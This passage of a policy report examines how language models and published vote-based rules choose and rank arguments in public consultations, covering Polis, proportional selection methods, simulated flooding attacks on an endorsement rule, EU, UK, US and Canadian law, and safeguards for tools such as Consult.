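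Ordinary consultations have no threshold, which makes the effect of selection harder to trace. An agency might change a rule because of one well-documented objection, or keep it despite thousands of complaints. Comparing the draft rule with the final one can reveal a change, but not whether the comments caused it. The agency may have already planned the change, or heard the same objection from legislators, companies or newspapers.

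Neither the evaluations of Consult nor Mahajan's audit of Canada's summary covered officials' decisions. Researchers could give comparable groups of officials different models' summaries of the same comments and ask each group what it would recommend.

### How many readings a new top three would move

The effect of a model change on attention depends heavily on how quickly readers lose interest as they go down the list. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed numbers.

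Suppose that 5,000 people visit a page with 40 arguments and each reads two, which makes 10,000 readings. The platform then changes its model. In one case, the argument in third place swaps with the one in 20th. In another, the arguments in second and third place swap with those in 20th and 21st. Everything else stays where it was. Attention could fall in four ways:

- **Shuffled:** every visitor gets a separate random order, so each argument receives 2.5% of the readings on average.
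- **Gradual:** attention is proportional to 1 / (1 + 0.15 × position), a formula that Hausladen uses to simulate voters in Munich. The top three arguments together receive 18.5%.
- **Steep:** the top three receive 25%, 20% and 15%, and the other 37 share the remaining 40% equally.
- **Top three only:** the page hides everything else, and the three arguments receive a third each.

| Attention | Readings in third place | Readings in 20th place | Readings that move, one swap | Readings that move, two swaps |
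|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual | 549 | 199 | 350 | 771 |
| Steep | 1,500 | 108 | 1,392 | 3,284 |
| Top three only | 3,333 | 0 | 3,333 | 6,667 |

Both cases are realistic because when two models ranked the arguments directly, their top threes typically had only one or two arguments in common. GRASP raised the average overlap to only about half.

A single swap between two arguments on the same side changes which reason readers see but not the balance of views. A swap between arguments on opposite sides can change that balance a lot. In the steep case, it would cut one side's share of all readings from half to 36%.

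The effect on opinion would still be small. Suppose an argument changes the mind of one reader in 50. In the steep case, the argument that drops out of the top three would persuade about 28 fewer people, and its replacement would persuade about 28 more. At most, about 56 of the 5,000 visitors, or 1.1%, would hold a different opinion as a result.

Likes would change far more than opinions. If one in five readers likes an argument, the argument that drops in the ranking would collect about 22 likes instead of 300. On a platform that shortlists by likes, changing the ranking model could therefore change the decision while barely changing public opinion.

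### What weakens the effect

Strong existing opinions limit a ranking's influence. The X algorithm changed people's views on current events but did not measurably change their party loyalty. A ranking will probably have more influence in a consultation on an unfamiliar technical question than in one on abortion or immigration, where most participants have heard the main arguments many times.

A resident may also follow a link from a neighbour or a campaign group, support the linked proposal and leave without looking at the list. Hale and colleagues think the homepage list mainly influenced visitors who wanted to sign something but had not yet decided which issues to support. The team's earlier research found that petitions reaching 100,000 signatures within three months had needed an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours. Much of that early support probably came from promotion outside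 the site.

Random order removes the advantage of a high position, but only among the arguments that are shuffled. If a model picks ten arguments out of 10,000 and the platform shows those ten in random order, the shuffling does not help the other 9,990.

Officials can guard against a poor summary by reading some of the original comments, although a sample can miss rare views. They have to choose the comments at random, because an official who reads the first 100 on a model's ranked list is still relying on the model.

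## Choosing arguments by participants' votes and published rules

A platform can use participants' votes, rather than a model's judgment of quality, to choose which arguments to show. But ranking by popularity alone lets the largest group's preferred arguments take all the displayed places. Some methods avoid this by selecting statements that opposing groups both accept. Others give every sizeable group a share of the places.

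### How Polis finds agreement across groups

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes how Polis groups participants by their votes on one another's statements, without using the statements' text. Hardly anyone votes on every statement, so Polis first fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together, and divides the map into groups using k-means, a standard clustering method.

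To rank the statements, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree and multiplies the estimates. The formula appears in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the non-profit behind Polis:

score = (agree + 1)/(votes + 2) for group 1 × (agree + 1)/(votes + 2) for group 2 × …

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half for a group that hasn't voted yet and keep the first few votes from producing an extreme value. Suppose everyone in two groups, one of 100 people and one of 20, votes on two statements.

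| | Group of 100 | Group of 20 | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90 agree | 10 agree | 100 of 120 | 91/102 × 11/22 = 0.45 |
| Statement Y | 70 agree | 15 agree | 85 of 120 | 71/102 × 16/22 = 0.51 |

X has more support overall, but Y comes first because clear majorities of both groups agree with it. The Computational Democracy Project presents this as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

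The protection gives small groups something close to a veto. If all 100 people in the large group agree with a statement and all 20 in the small group disagree, it scores 0.05. A statement that half of each group agrees with scores 0.25, although it has 60 supporters instead of 100. An unpopular but necessary measure, such as a tax that one group would pay, will therefore rank low however good the arguments for it are.

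Polis partly makes up for this by also listing the statements that set each group apart. For each statement, it measures how much more likely a group's members are to vote a certain way than everyone else is, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains that these lists let participants see the positions of people who think differently.

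### How much depends on the groups

The winner can change if the software draws the groups differently. Suppose it divides the same 120 people, with the same votes, into two groups of 60, and the supporters of each statement are spread evenly between them. X then scores 0.68 and Y 0.49, so X wins.

The number of groups is also hard to reproduce. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) studied 119 real Polis conversations and was able to compare the number of groups Polis had reported with a fresh calculation for 112 of them. The two numbers matched in only 70. Anyone who wants to check a Polis ranking therefore needs the exact grouping as well as the votes.

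Even with fixed groups, there is more than one way to define support across them. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Blair and colleagues show how this differs from multiplying the groups' approval rates. Suppose a group of 70 and a group of 30 vote on two statements, and each statement gets 60 approvals. The first is supported by 60% of each group, while the second is supported by all 30 people in the small group but only 30 of the 70 in the large one. Remesh's method ranks the first statement higher, by 0.60 to 0.43. Multiplying the rates ranks the second higher, by 0.43 to 0.36, even though most of the large group rejects it.

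Blair and colleagues argue that no single division of participants into groups can capture every important disagreement. Their alternative divides participants by each statement in turn, into those who approve it and those who don't, and averages a statement's score over all these divisions. In one version, a statement scores highly if many pairs of its supporters disagree about other statements. In tests on data from French elections and a Polis conversation about Seattle's minimum wage, the new scores changed much less than Polis's scores did when votes were missing.

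Some vote-based methods also use language models to estimate missing votes. Remesh predicts how participants would have voted on statements they never saw, partly from a language model's numerical representation of the text. A mistaken prediction can move a statement up or down the ranking, even though the model doesn't judge whether the statement is good.

### Giving each group its share of the places

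Proportional methods start from the idea that if a slate has *k* places and *n* people take part, any *n*/*k* people who want the same thing have a claim to one place, whether or not other groups agree. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, call the basic version justified representation. It requires that whenever *n*/*k* or more people all approve the same argument, at least one of them approves an argument on the slate.

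Suppose that 100 people fall into groups of 45, 35 and 20, and each group approves only its own arguments. On a slate with three places, a group needs at least 34 people to be guaranteed a place, so the slate must include an argument from each of the two larger groups but can leave out the smallest group's. With five places, 20 people are enough, so the slate must also include an argument from the smallest group.

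This requirement is weak because a few popular arguments can satisfy it, leaving the other places on the slate open to any argument. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, cite earlier work in which one or two arguments typically satisfied the requirement for a slate of eight. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, requires each argument on the slate to represent about the same number of people.

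A simple procedure comes close to this. In the example with five places, it works like this:

1. The software picks the argument with the most approvals, an x, and sets aside 20 of its 45 supporters.
2. Of the 80 people left, 35 approve y, so a y comes next and 20 of them drop out.
3. The largest remaining group is the 25 supporters of x, who get a second x.
4. The 20 supporters of z get the fourth place.
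5. No remaining group has 20 people, so the software fills the last place by another method, such as a random draw.

Hafid and colleagues compared several such procedures on Remesh data from six questions about the right to protest, each with between 105 and 307 US participants. They counted participants as unrepresented if they approved none of the selected statements. On the two controversial questions, selecting the most popular statements left about as many people unrepresented as selecting at random, or more. Selecting statements with support across political groups worked better, and the proportional methods usually worked best when only two or three statements were selected. When more were selected, a method based simply on variety sometimes did better than the two standard proportional methods.

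The best statement on the proportional methods' slates also had about as much support across political groups as the best one on the popularity slates. The proportional methods don't require information about participants' politics, unlike the method based on political groups.

The first comparison covered only two controversial questions, which is little evidence for a general rule, and Remesh had predicted many of the votes. Hafid and colleagues repeated it on 174 groups of five people in the UK who had all voted on one another's opinions. The proportional methods again did better than popularity when the slate had at least two places, although choosing two opinions out of five is very different from choosing ten out of 10,000.

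The researchers also asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to pick a representative set of statements. It sometimes returned too few and did worse than most of the other methods. The test was hard for the model because it was given only the text and had to predict who would approve each statement, while the other methods had the votes.

### Question slates in twelve deliberations

Proportionality can also be used to test slates that people or models have already chosen. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) applied it to deliberative polls, where small groups propose questions and a panel of experts answers five to 15 of them. They checked whether the questions moderators had chosen represented the participants in 12 sessions from three deliberations, one about US political reform and two about AI.

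Participants hadn't voted on all the questions, so the researchers estimated their preferences from the text. They assumed that people care most about questions similar to their own, and measured similarity with an embedding model. They looked for the largest group in which one unasked question would have served every member better than the slate did. The score is the size of that group divided by *n*/*k*. A score above 1 means that a group large enough to have a claim to a question did not get one.

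In the first session, 57 people took part and the experts answered eight questions, so each group of about seven people had a claim to one question. The largest neglected group had six members, which gives a score of 0.84.

| How the questions were chosen | Average score over 12 sessions | Sessions with a score below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| By moderators | 1.10 | 6 |
| At random (average of 100 draws) | 1.25 | 0 |
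| By an optimisation program, from participants' questions | 0.37 | 12 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average of 100 slates) | 0.82 | 9 |
| Written by GPT-4o (best of 100 slates) | 0.44 | 12 |

The optimisation program represented people better than the moderators did in all 12 sessions, and the average GPT-4o slate did so in ten. In the worst case, the moderators' choice scored 2.23, compared with 1.27 for a random draw.

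The comparison favours the algorithms, though. The program searched for the slate with the lowest possible score, so it was bound to win, and the researchers picked the best GPT-4o slate by the same score. The average GPT-4o slate is a fairer comparison, but three of its ten wins were narrow (1.018 against 1.021, 0.785 against 0.800 and 0.778 against 0.842). Moderators also have aims that the score doesn't measure, such as choosing questions an expert can answer. One question the program chose in the first session was how to change the system so that voting benefits all Americans, which is probably close to what many people asked but hard to answer usefully.

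The results don't depend much on the choice of embedding model. When De and colleagues optimised a slate with one embedding model and scored it with another, the slate still scored below 1 every time. But nobody asked the participants whether they felt represented, and embeddings can mistake questions about the same subject for questions that express the same concern.

The study supports having a model draft a slate that a moderator then checks. De and colleagues have built their test into the Stanford platform, so moderators can compare several drafts before the panel begins. Choosing from participants' own questions also lets people recognise their own words, an advantage the score doesn't measure.

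### A rule that participants can recompute

In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) argue that no model should choose the arguments people see before a binding vote. They want a published rule to choose them instead, a procedure announced in advance whose result any participant can recompute from public data. They set seven criteria for such a rule, each with a test.

| Criterion | Test |
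|---|---|
| Determinism | The same data and settings always give the same slate |
| Evidence locality | Changing an argument outside a stated neighbourhood doesn't change the score |
| Author blindness | Swapping the authors' names doesn't change the ranking |
| Semantic abstinence | Replacing each text with a code number doesn't change the slate |
| Reproducibility | An auditor can reconstruct any past slate from the archive |
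| Contestability | Every score breaks down into parts that people can trace to public records |
| Configurability | Each participant can change the settings and see the effect |

By their count, a ranker trained on data fails four of the seven by design. A language model could do somewhat better, because the platform can remove names before the model reads anything. If the platform also uses an open-weight model and publishes the exact version, prompt and input, others can rerun the ranking. But a language model has to read the text, and its ranking doesn't break down into parts that a participant could check.

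The rule that Syed and colleagues propose relies on two kinds of public record. One is endorsements, which are votes that cite a particular argument as the reason. The other is links, in which participants state that one argument rebuts or reinforces another. An argument's score is

own endorsements + α × endorsements of the arguments it reinforces + β × endorsements of the arguments it rebuts

The links resemble the attack scores in GRASP, but are asserted by people rather than by a model. An argument gets credit for the arguments it links to but not for the links it receives, so a group can't raise an argument by aiming hundreds of links at it.

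Syed and colleagues illustrate the rule with a vote on extending a city's night buses, with α and β both set to 0.5.

| Argument for the extension | Endorsements | What it links to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 23:00 | 46 | Nothing | 46 |
| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | Rebuts an objection about noise (9) | 31 + 4.5 = 35.5 |
| The city already has the buses, so the extra cost is small | 12 | Rebuts an objection about school repairs (39) | 12 + 19.5 = 31.5 |
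| Shift workers mostly have low incomes | 4 | Reinforces the first argument (46) | 4 + 23 = 27 |
| Fewer cars at night means lower emissions | 3 | Nothing | 3 |

If the screen has room for two arguments per side, voters see the top two. A participant who thinks the cost argument should be shown can check its 12 endorsements and its link, and see that it fell four points short.

Participants can also change the settings. For example, someone who wants to see replies to popular objections can raise β. With β at 0.8, the cost argument scores 43.2 and moves into second place. The platform's default is important because most people will probably never change the settings.

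A published rule still leaves the operator some power, because whoever runs the server decides which endorsements are in the database. Syed and colleagues therefore want participants to keep copies of the data and run the rule on their own computers, using existing peer-to-peer software called DDP2P. They have not tested the rule on DDP2P.

### What the simulations found

All the evidence for the rule comes from about 17,000 computer simulations. A typical run has 1,000 simulated voters, who arrive one at a time and see up to 20 arguments on each side. Half of them vote and endorse an argument they were shown, 40% vote without citing one, and 10% write a new argument. By the end, each side has about 50 arguments, which together contain nearly all of the 30 reasons the researchers listed for that side. The simulated voters never change their minds, so the runs can show what people would see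 but not whether it would persuade them.

The main measure is coverage, the share of a side's reasons that appear on the slate. In a typical run without manipulation, average coverage was 0.81. A program that chose the slate by reading the list of reasons in each argument reached 0.84, so choosing without reading the arguments lowered coverage by only about 0.03. Most of the remaining shortfall of about 0.16 arose because early voters arrived before other participants had written some of the arguments. No ranking method can fix that, but organisers could collect arguments for a few weeks before opening the vote.

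Syed and colleagues conclude that even the best opaque ranker could gain only about three points of coverage, which is true of their simulation because voters saw 20 of about 50 arguments, so nearly any choice would cover most of the reasons. Real platforms may have to choose ten arguments out of 10,000. When the simulated slate had only five places, the rule's coverage fell to 0.45. A program that could read the arguments could pick five with little overlap, so its advantage would probably be much larger when space is short.

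When every author gave genuine reasons, the rule also covered about as many reasons as a random slate (0.821 against 0.818). Its order was slightly better. The first five arguments covered 47% of the reasons, compared with 45% in a random order. The rule captured 76% of the endorsements that a slate of that size could contain, compared with 49% for a random slate, but this is expected because it ranks by endorsements.

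The rule had a clearer advantage when many submissions contained no real reasons. When 70% of new arguments failed to justify their side, coverage was up to 0.58 under the rule and 0.51 for random slates. Nearly all of the gain came from the links, because empty comments had few endorsements and rarely linked to popular arguments.

This result depends on real voters behaving like the simulated ones, who endorsed arguments worded like their own position and so seldom endorsed empty comments. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage would disappear if real voters endorsed slogans as readily as reasoned arguments. They call measuring whether voters do this the most valuable next step.

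### Flooding by a coordinated group

A group can damage the slate by submitting many arguments that make the same points. In the simulated attack, every member of a coalition writes an argument based on the same two reasons and links it to the most endorsed arguments. Each link gives the new argument a share of their endorsements, so the coalition's arguments rise to the top.

Syed and colleagues tested a defence that limits how much a link counts. It multiplies the link's normal weight by the number of different people who asserted the link, divided by the number who have voted on the side it points to. If one person asserted the link and 500 have voted on that side, the link counts for 1/500 of its normal weight.

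| Coalition's share of voters | Coverage, all links count fully | Coverage, links weighted by author count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 15% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The study's abstract reports a fall from 0.81 to 0.34, or to 0.44 with the defence, but doesn't state the size of the coalition. A summary table lists the 0.34 and 0.44 under a coalition of 25% of the voters. In the detailed results, those figures come from coalitions of 15% and 20%, and a 25% coalition does more damage.

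The damage was also uneven between the two sides, which these averages don't show. With a 15% coalition and the defence in place, coverage averaged 0.52, but 58% of voters saw fewer than half of the reasons on at least one side.

Against a coalition of a quarter of the voters, random slates had higher total coverage (0.44) than the rule, as did a plain count of endorsements without links. The links that help keep empty comments off the slate therefore also let a coalition flood it. The rule still protected people who read only the top of the list. During the largest attack, its first five arguments covered 32% of the reasons, compared with 19% for a random slate.

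Most of the drop in coverage came from repetition rather than the number of submissions. When the same coalition wrote just as much but chose its reasons independently, coverage fell only to 0.75. When members signed one another's links to get around the limit, the tactic backfired because the coalition produced fewer copies. Coverage recovered to 0.76 when they signed in groups of 50.

But a real campaign may not care about coverage and may just want its own message on every screen. Syed and colleagues also simulated a coalition that wrote ordinary arguments and linked them to the most popular one on its side. Coverage hardly changed, so they call the tactic harmless, though they accept that it can get the coalition's arguments seen. Whether this is manipulation is debatable, since linking a point to a popular one is also a normal way to argue.

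The simulations assume that nobody can vote twice. On a platform with open registration, one person could create a coalition alone by registering several accounts. Repetition is also common without bad intent, as the campaign letters in the US consultation on food-assistance shops show.

### Whether a model should read the arguments

Syed and colleagues argue that people can settle a dispute about a published rule. Someone who objects to a slate can show that a count or a link is wrong, or argue publicly that a setting is unfair. Someone who objects to a model's ranking can't settle the matter, even if the ranking was good. The paper compares the rule to the secret ballot, which people defend because a fair vote requires it, not because it measures preferences more accurately. Syed and colleagues don't claim that models rank badly, and on their view, a test in which a model chose better slates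 would not change the conclusion.

That argument is strongest for binding votes, the subject of the study. In an ordinary consultation, where officials read the results and then decide, an organiser might accept a selection that is harder to check, provided it includes more of what officials need to know.

Votes can miss an important objection that few people have endorsed. In the night-bus example, one objection is that the new rosters would break the drivers' agreement on rest periods. If true, this could stop the plan, but the objection has only two endorsements. When links count fully, it scores 21.5 because it reinforces a popular objection, but it ranks third of the four objections and just misses a screen that shows two. If one person asserted the link and the limit on links applies, it scores about 2.3 and ranks last. The limit, which defends against flooding, therefore also removes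 most of the help that the rule gives to little-known arguments. A model that reads the text could recognise a claim about a legal obligation and flag it for an official, who could check the agreement.

Proportional methods also fail to protect an argument that only the drivers have thought of, because with 5,000 participants and ten places, a group needs 500 people to be entitled to a place. Syed and colleagues list fairness to minority positions as a question they have not examined.

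Late arguments face a similar problem, because under the endorsement rule a new argument with no endorsements and no links to endorsed arguments scores zero, however good it is. A platform can give new arguments a chance without using a model. Polis, for example, decides which statement to show next partly by how few votes it has. According to *It Takes Three to Converse*, a brand-new statement gets roughly ten times the priority of one with 20 evenly divided votes. But this approach needs many readers, since giving each of 10,000 arguments 20 votes would require 200,000 votes, or 40 from each of 5,000 visitors.

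GPT-4o's question slates usually represented participants somewhat better than moderators' did, which is another reason to use models. But these results don't show that GPT-4o would beat a published rule. In every session, the program that chose from participants' own questions had a lower (better) score than the average GPT-4o slate, and anyone with the questions and the embedding model could check its selection. However, the program uses the questions' text, so it would fail the test of semantic abstinence.

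A platform could also let a model read the arguments beforehand but keep it out of the selection. Syed and colleagues allow something like this in their design, where a model can suggest labels for the reasons in a newly submitted argument and the argument's author can correct them. The labels help auditors judge a slate but don't affect which arguments appear on it.

The same approach could help against flooding. A model could group near-identical submissions, and a published rule could then treat each group as one argument. This would reduce repetition, which causes most of the harm from flooding, and leave fewer arguments to vote on. The model could still hide a new point by grouping it with an old one, as happens in theme coding. But the platform could publish every group, and an author who disagreed with the grouping could ask for their argument to be listed separately.

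## Who must explain and answer for the selection

People can only challenge how a model has sorted or ranked their comment if they can find out what it did. Suppose the city's software files the nurse's objection to stopping the buses at eleven under "cost of transport" and ranks it 4,120th. To challenge that, the nurse would need:

- notice that a model did the work;
- the model's exact version and prompt, so that someone else can repeat the step;
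- the original comments, including other people's;
- a reason for the placement;
- someone with the power to change it.

The nurse can show that "cost" is the wrong label just by pointing to the comment. The rank is harder to dispute because it depends on how the comment compares with the 4,119 above it.

A language model can plausibly explain almost any placement in a ranking, but the explanation is also generated text. It may not describe how the model reached its answer, and this is hard to check. Syed and colleagues therefore want the explanation to be the calculation itself, not an account that another model writes afterwards.

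None of the main rules in the EU, the UK, the United States or Canada gives participants all five.

### What EU law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires online platforms that use recommender systems to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria that determine what users see first, and why some criteria count for more than others. The Act defines recommender systems to include automated methods of ordering information on a screen, so a model that ranks arguments would qualify.

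It is less clear that Article 27 would apply to a civic platform. The Act covers services normally provided for payment, and a free website that a city runs as part of its public duties may not count. A company that sells civic software to cities is paid, but Article 27 exempts small firms. Even where the article applies, the nurse couldn't learn from a general list of criteria why one comment ranked 4,120th.

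The strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, far more than any city's consultation website has. According to the law firm DLA Piper, these platforms must assess their effects on civic discourse and elections. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) covers election risks on the same platforms.

The EU's AI Act has a category that looks more relevant, for AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The Act classifies these election systems as high-risk, so they are legal but must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits the category to systems that the provider intends to affect voters' choices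 or turnout and whose output people see directly.

| Inside the category | Outside the category |
|---|---|
| A tool that recommends parties by comparing a voter's answers with their positions | A general recommender system that sometimes shows political content |
| A chatbot that political actors use to win support for a candidate or policy | A tool that analyses and presents information objectively, only to inform people |
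| Software that targets political advertisements | Software that plans a campaign's rallies and staffing |

An ordinary consultation falls outside because it involves no election or referendum. Before a local referendum, the answer would depend on the provider's purpose. A neutral platform that used a model to show voters the best arguments on both sides would probably be outside. A campaign that used the same model to find the argument most likely to win over each voter would be inside, even if both uses had the same effect on the result. The draft doesn't include argument ranking among its examples or explain whether a vote on a participatory budget counts as a referendum.

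Adding a human reviewer would not by itself remove a system from the high-risk category, since the classification depends on purpose. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy welcomes much of the draft but asks the Commission to also classify as high-risk recommender systems specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. That would help with deliberate manipulation, but not with a model that favours one side by accident.

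The high-risk rules do not yet apply in this area. The law firm Cooley reports that a regulation postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, and according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they will apply to this category from 2 December 2027. The Commission planned to finish its guidelines on high-risk classification by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explains that the guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

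Notice comes under a different part of the Act, Article 50, which the European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). This article requires public bodies and companies to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. A consultation summary could qualify. But the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, which a ministry would normally do. Ranking or labelling people's own comments doesn't generate such a text.

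Syed and colleagues argue that their published rule would comply with both EU laws without extra work, because everything about it is already public. The AI Act may not apply to it. Under the Commission's draft, a voting-advice questionnaire with fixed scoring is not an AI system, and the rule is similar because it only adds up endorsements and links.

### Consult's transparency record

British public bodies publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools in a standard format. The UK government's May 2025 record for Consult includes some of the information a participant would need.

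| What a participant needs | What Consult's record provides |
|---|---|
| Notice | A public description of the tool, but no list of the consultations that use it |
| Model version and prompt | The model's name, GPT-4o, and open-source code, but the "model version" is the version of the programming interface |
| Original comments | Nothing about whether respondents can read one another's answers |
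| A reason for each placement | The model gives a reason for each theme it assigns, but the record doesn't mention showing it to respondents |
| Someone who can change it | Officials can edit any output, and members of the public have to raise complaints with the department |

According to the record, Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. Consult doesn't decide policy, but its labels affect what is counted in the report.

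The record openly describes the model's decision-making as opaque and notes unresolved legal concerns about ensuring that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". But it is out of date. It lists Consult as "pre-deployment", with a limited number of test users, although the UK government now counts 38 live consultations. When the evaluation of the Department for Transport's own tool came out, the tool had already analysed 200,000 responses, but the department had not yet published the record it had drafted.

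### Duties to consider what people wrote

English consultation law doesn't require a public body to explain its software, but a court can overturn a decision if the body didn't conscientiously consider the responses. This duty is one of the Gunning principles, which come from a 1985 case and which the Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. They also require a public body to consult while its plans can still change and to give people enough information and time to respond.

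The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* applies the last principle to AI. The institute, which trains public bodies to run consultations, argues that if a tool's summary leaves out or misrepresents people's responses, the decision-maker has not conscientiously considered them. It also warns that an AI-written assessment with undetected errors might not meet the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect groups such as disabled people.

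The legal risk from minor errors is probably overstated. Ministers have never had to read every response themselves, and English courts let them rely on officials' summaries that cover the important points. The cases cited in The Consultation Institute's *AI in Public Consultation* are older than the AI tools, so they don't settle how much checking a court would expect, and the institute treats this as an open question. Courts still apply the Gunning principles, as they did in a school inspections case described by Goudie (2025) in *Consultation*. But Randhawa (2025), in *Public law update*, finds that judges are narrowing the circumstances in which the principles apply.

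US federal agencies must consider the comments on a proposed rule, and courts require them to respond to every significant one. A comment is significant if it raises a point that could change the rule, even if only one person makes it. In 2024 the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not adequately answered one such objection. An agency that uses a model to sort comments therefore needs more than a table of the most common themes. The model must also find a legal or technical objection raised in only one of thousands of comments.

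However, a commenter can enforce the duty only by suing, which is easier for companies and organised groups than for individuals. The duty also doesn't require an agency to disclose how it sorted the comments. AI may also increase the number of comments that deserve a reply. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people write mock comments on a policy proposal with or without a language model's help. Reviewers rated the assisted comments higher, regardless of the writer's education.

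Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, comes closest to the nurse's list. It requires federal departments to assess a system's impact, give notice, explain its decisions and offer people a way to challenge them. But it covers administrative decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone gets a benefit. Sorting comments on national policy isn't that kind of decision, so the directive probably doesn't apply.

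The Canadian ministry ISED nevertheless disclosed that it used language models in its consultation on AI strategy, and it published the raw responses and the experts' reports. Scassa says this openness let Michael Geist criticize the summary without a long wait for government records. Mahajan's audit also needed the raw responses, and neither critic had ISED's prompts. The original comments may therefore be the most useful of the five items on the list, because people who have them can test a result without understanding the model that produced it, though in this case nobody outside the ministry could correct the summary.

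### What each safeguard would catch

The law leaves most of these choices to organisers. The main safeguards catch different mistakes.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running several models and sending disagreements to people | Comments that models interpret differently | Mistakes that all the models make |
| Coverage audit | Groups of comments unlike anything in the summary | Summaries that mention a subject but reverse people's views on it |
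| Fixed model version | Changes caused by a supplier's update | Any bias in the chosen version |
| Links to original comments | Invented, softened or distorted claims | Comments that nothing links to |
| Human review | Visible mistakes in the results | Missing points and plausible mistakes |
| Letting participants correct their labels | Misreadings that the author can spot | Mistakes affecting people who don't check |

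Running several models can create a lot of work. In the US study of comments on food-assistance shops, four models chose themes from a fixed list, and all four agreed on only 30% of the comments. People would have to read about 880 of the 1,260 comments to settle every disagreement. If they read only those where the models disagreed on stance or chose at least three different themes, the number would fall to about 270. But they would then skip about 620 comments on which the models were split between two themes.

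A city can easily specify a fixed model version, but that doesn't guarantee it can repeat a result. The supplier may withdraw the version, and the Department for Transport notes that its tool's results vary between runs even when nothing has changed. A city that expects complaints should therefore save every output as well as the version and prompt. An open-weight model would also let outsiders run the same version after the supplier stops offering it.

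Human review works well for mistakes that are easy to see. In a trial of PlanAI, a tool that summarises comments on local development plans, planners in Greenwich noticed that it had attached some comments to the wrong policies. Some reports from the trial also failed to show how many people had raised each issue, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) from MHCLG, the UK's local government ministry. Officials had the tool's settings adjusted to fix this. Missing points and labels that are wrong but plausible are much harder to notice, especially when reviewers work quickly. The Incubator for AI reports that reviewers in the Scottish test of Consult spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

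Reviewers also have different roles in the two British tools. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, promises that officials will always review both Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them. The Department for Transport requires a review of the themes but makes checking the sorting optional, because it would rather people spend their time on the theme list and on reading responses for the final report. That is a reasonable use of limited time, but it means there might be nobody checking where the tool put the nurse's comment.

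As a compromise, people can label a small random sample of comments without seeing the model's answers. If the model mislabels 10% of comments, a sample of 200 would usually give an estimate between 6% and 14%. A sample that small would contain few comments expressing rare views, so it would be a poor check on how the model labels them.

Participants know best what they meant, so letting them correct their own labels could catch mistakes that reviewers would miss. The platform could show each person the themes it had assigned to their comments and offer the option "none of these fits". If many people chose that option, officials would know that the list lacked a theme. However, people with time and confidence would make most of the corrections, and a campaign could ask its supporters to relabel their comments to move one theme up the table. Publishing the totals before and after corrections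 would make such a campaign visible.

A participant can also correct a label much more easily than a rank. The nurse can ask for the label "getting home at night" instead of "cost" without affecting anyone else's comment. But if the nurse's comment moves into the top ten, another comment has to drop out, so somebody has to judge between them.

Some planners offer an opt-out instead. MHCLG reports that about 5% of respondents to a recent consultation by Greater Cambridge's planning service asked it not to use AI to summarise their comments, and staff analysed those comments by hand. This respects people's wishes and may keep some of them from staying away. But it doesn't protect the other 95%, and the hand-read comments aren't a fair test of the tool because people who distrust AI are more likely to opt out.

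### Whether good performance is enough

Syed and colleagues believe that an opaque selector is unacceptable in a binding process, however well it performs. They compare it to an accurate vote count that nobody can audit. They accept the result of an experiment in which people found more common ground through a model's statements than through a human mediator's, but they would still keep such a model out of a binding process because nobody can reconstruct its reasoning.

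The comparison with a vote count is imperfect because no order of arguments is correct in the way a vote total is. A good performance score is therefore less convincing, since it measures only agreement with some people's judgement. Recomputing a list is also less valuable than recounting votes, because a participant would learn only that the platform followed its rule, not whether the rule produced a good selection.

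The requirement that a selector not read the arguments would also rule out human editors. Deliberative polls usually give participants briefing material that organisers have chosen and balanced, and no participant can recompute that choice. Syed and colleagues could reply that people can question an editor and demand a replacement. But people can also do this with an official who takes responsibility for a model's results. The disagreement then depends largely on whether that official checks the results and has time to change them.

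Supporters of tools like Consult point to the expense, delays and unread responses that come with manual analysis. According to the UK government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, analysing around 500 public consultations a year costs an estimated £20 million. At the Department for Transport, sorting responses by hand typically takes more than half of a consultation's budget and can last months. Analysts sometimes read only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, while the department's tool processes all of them. A comment may therefore have more influence if a model processes it imperfectly than if nobody reads it.

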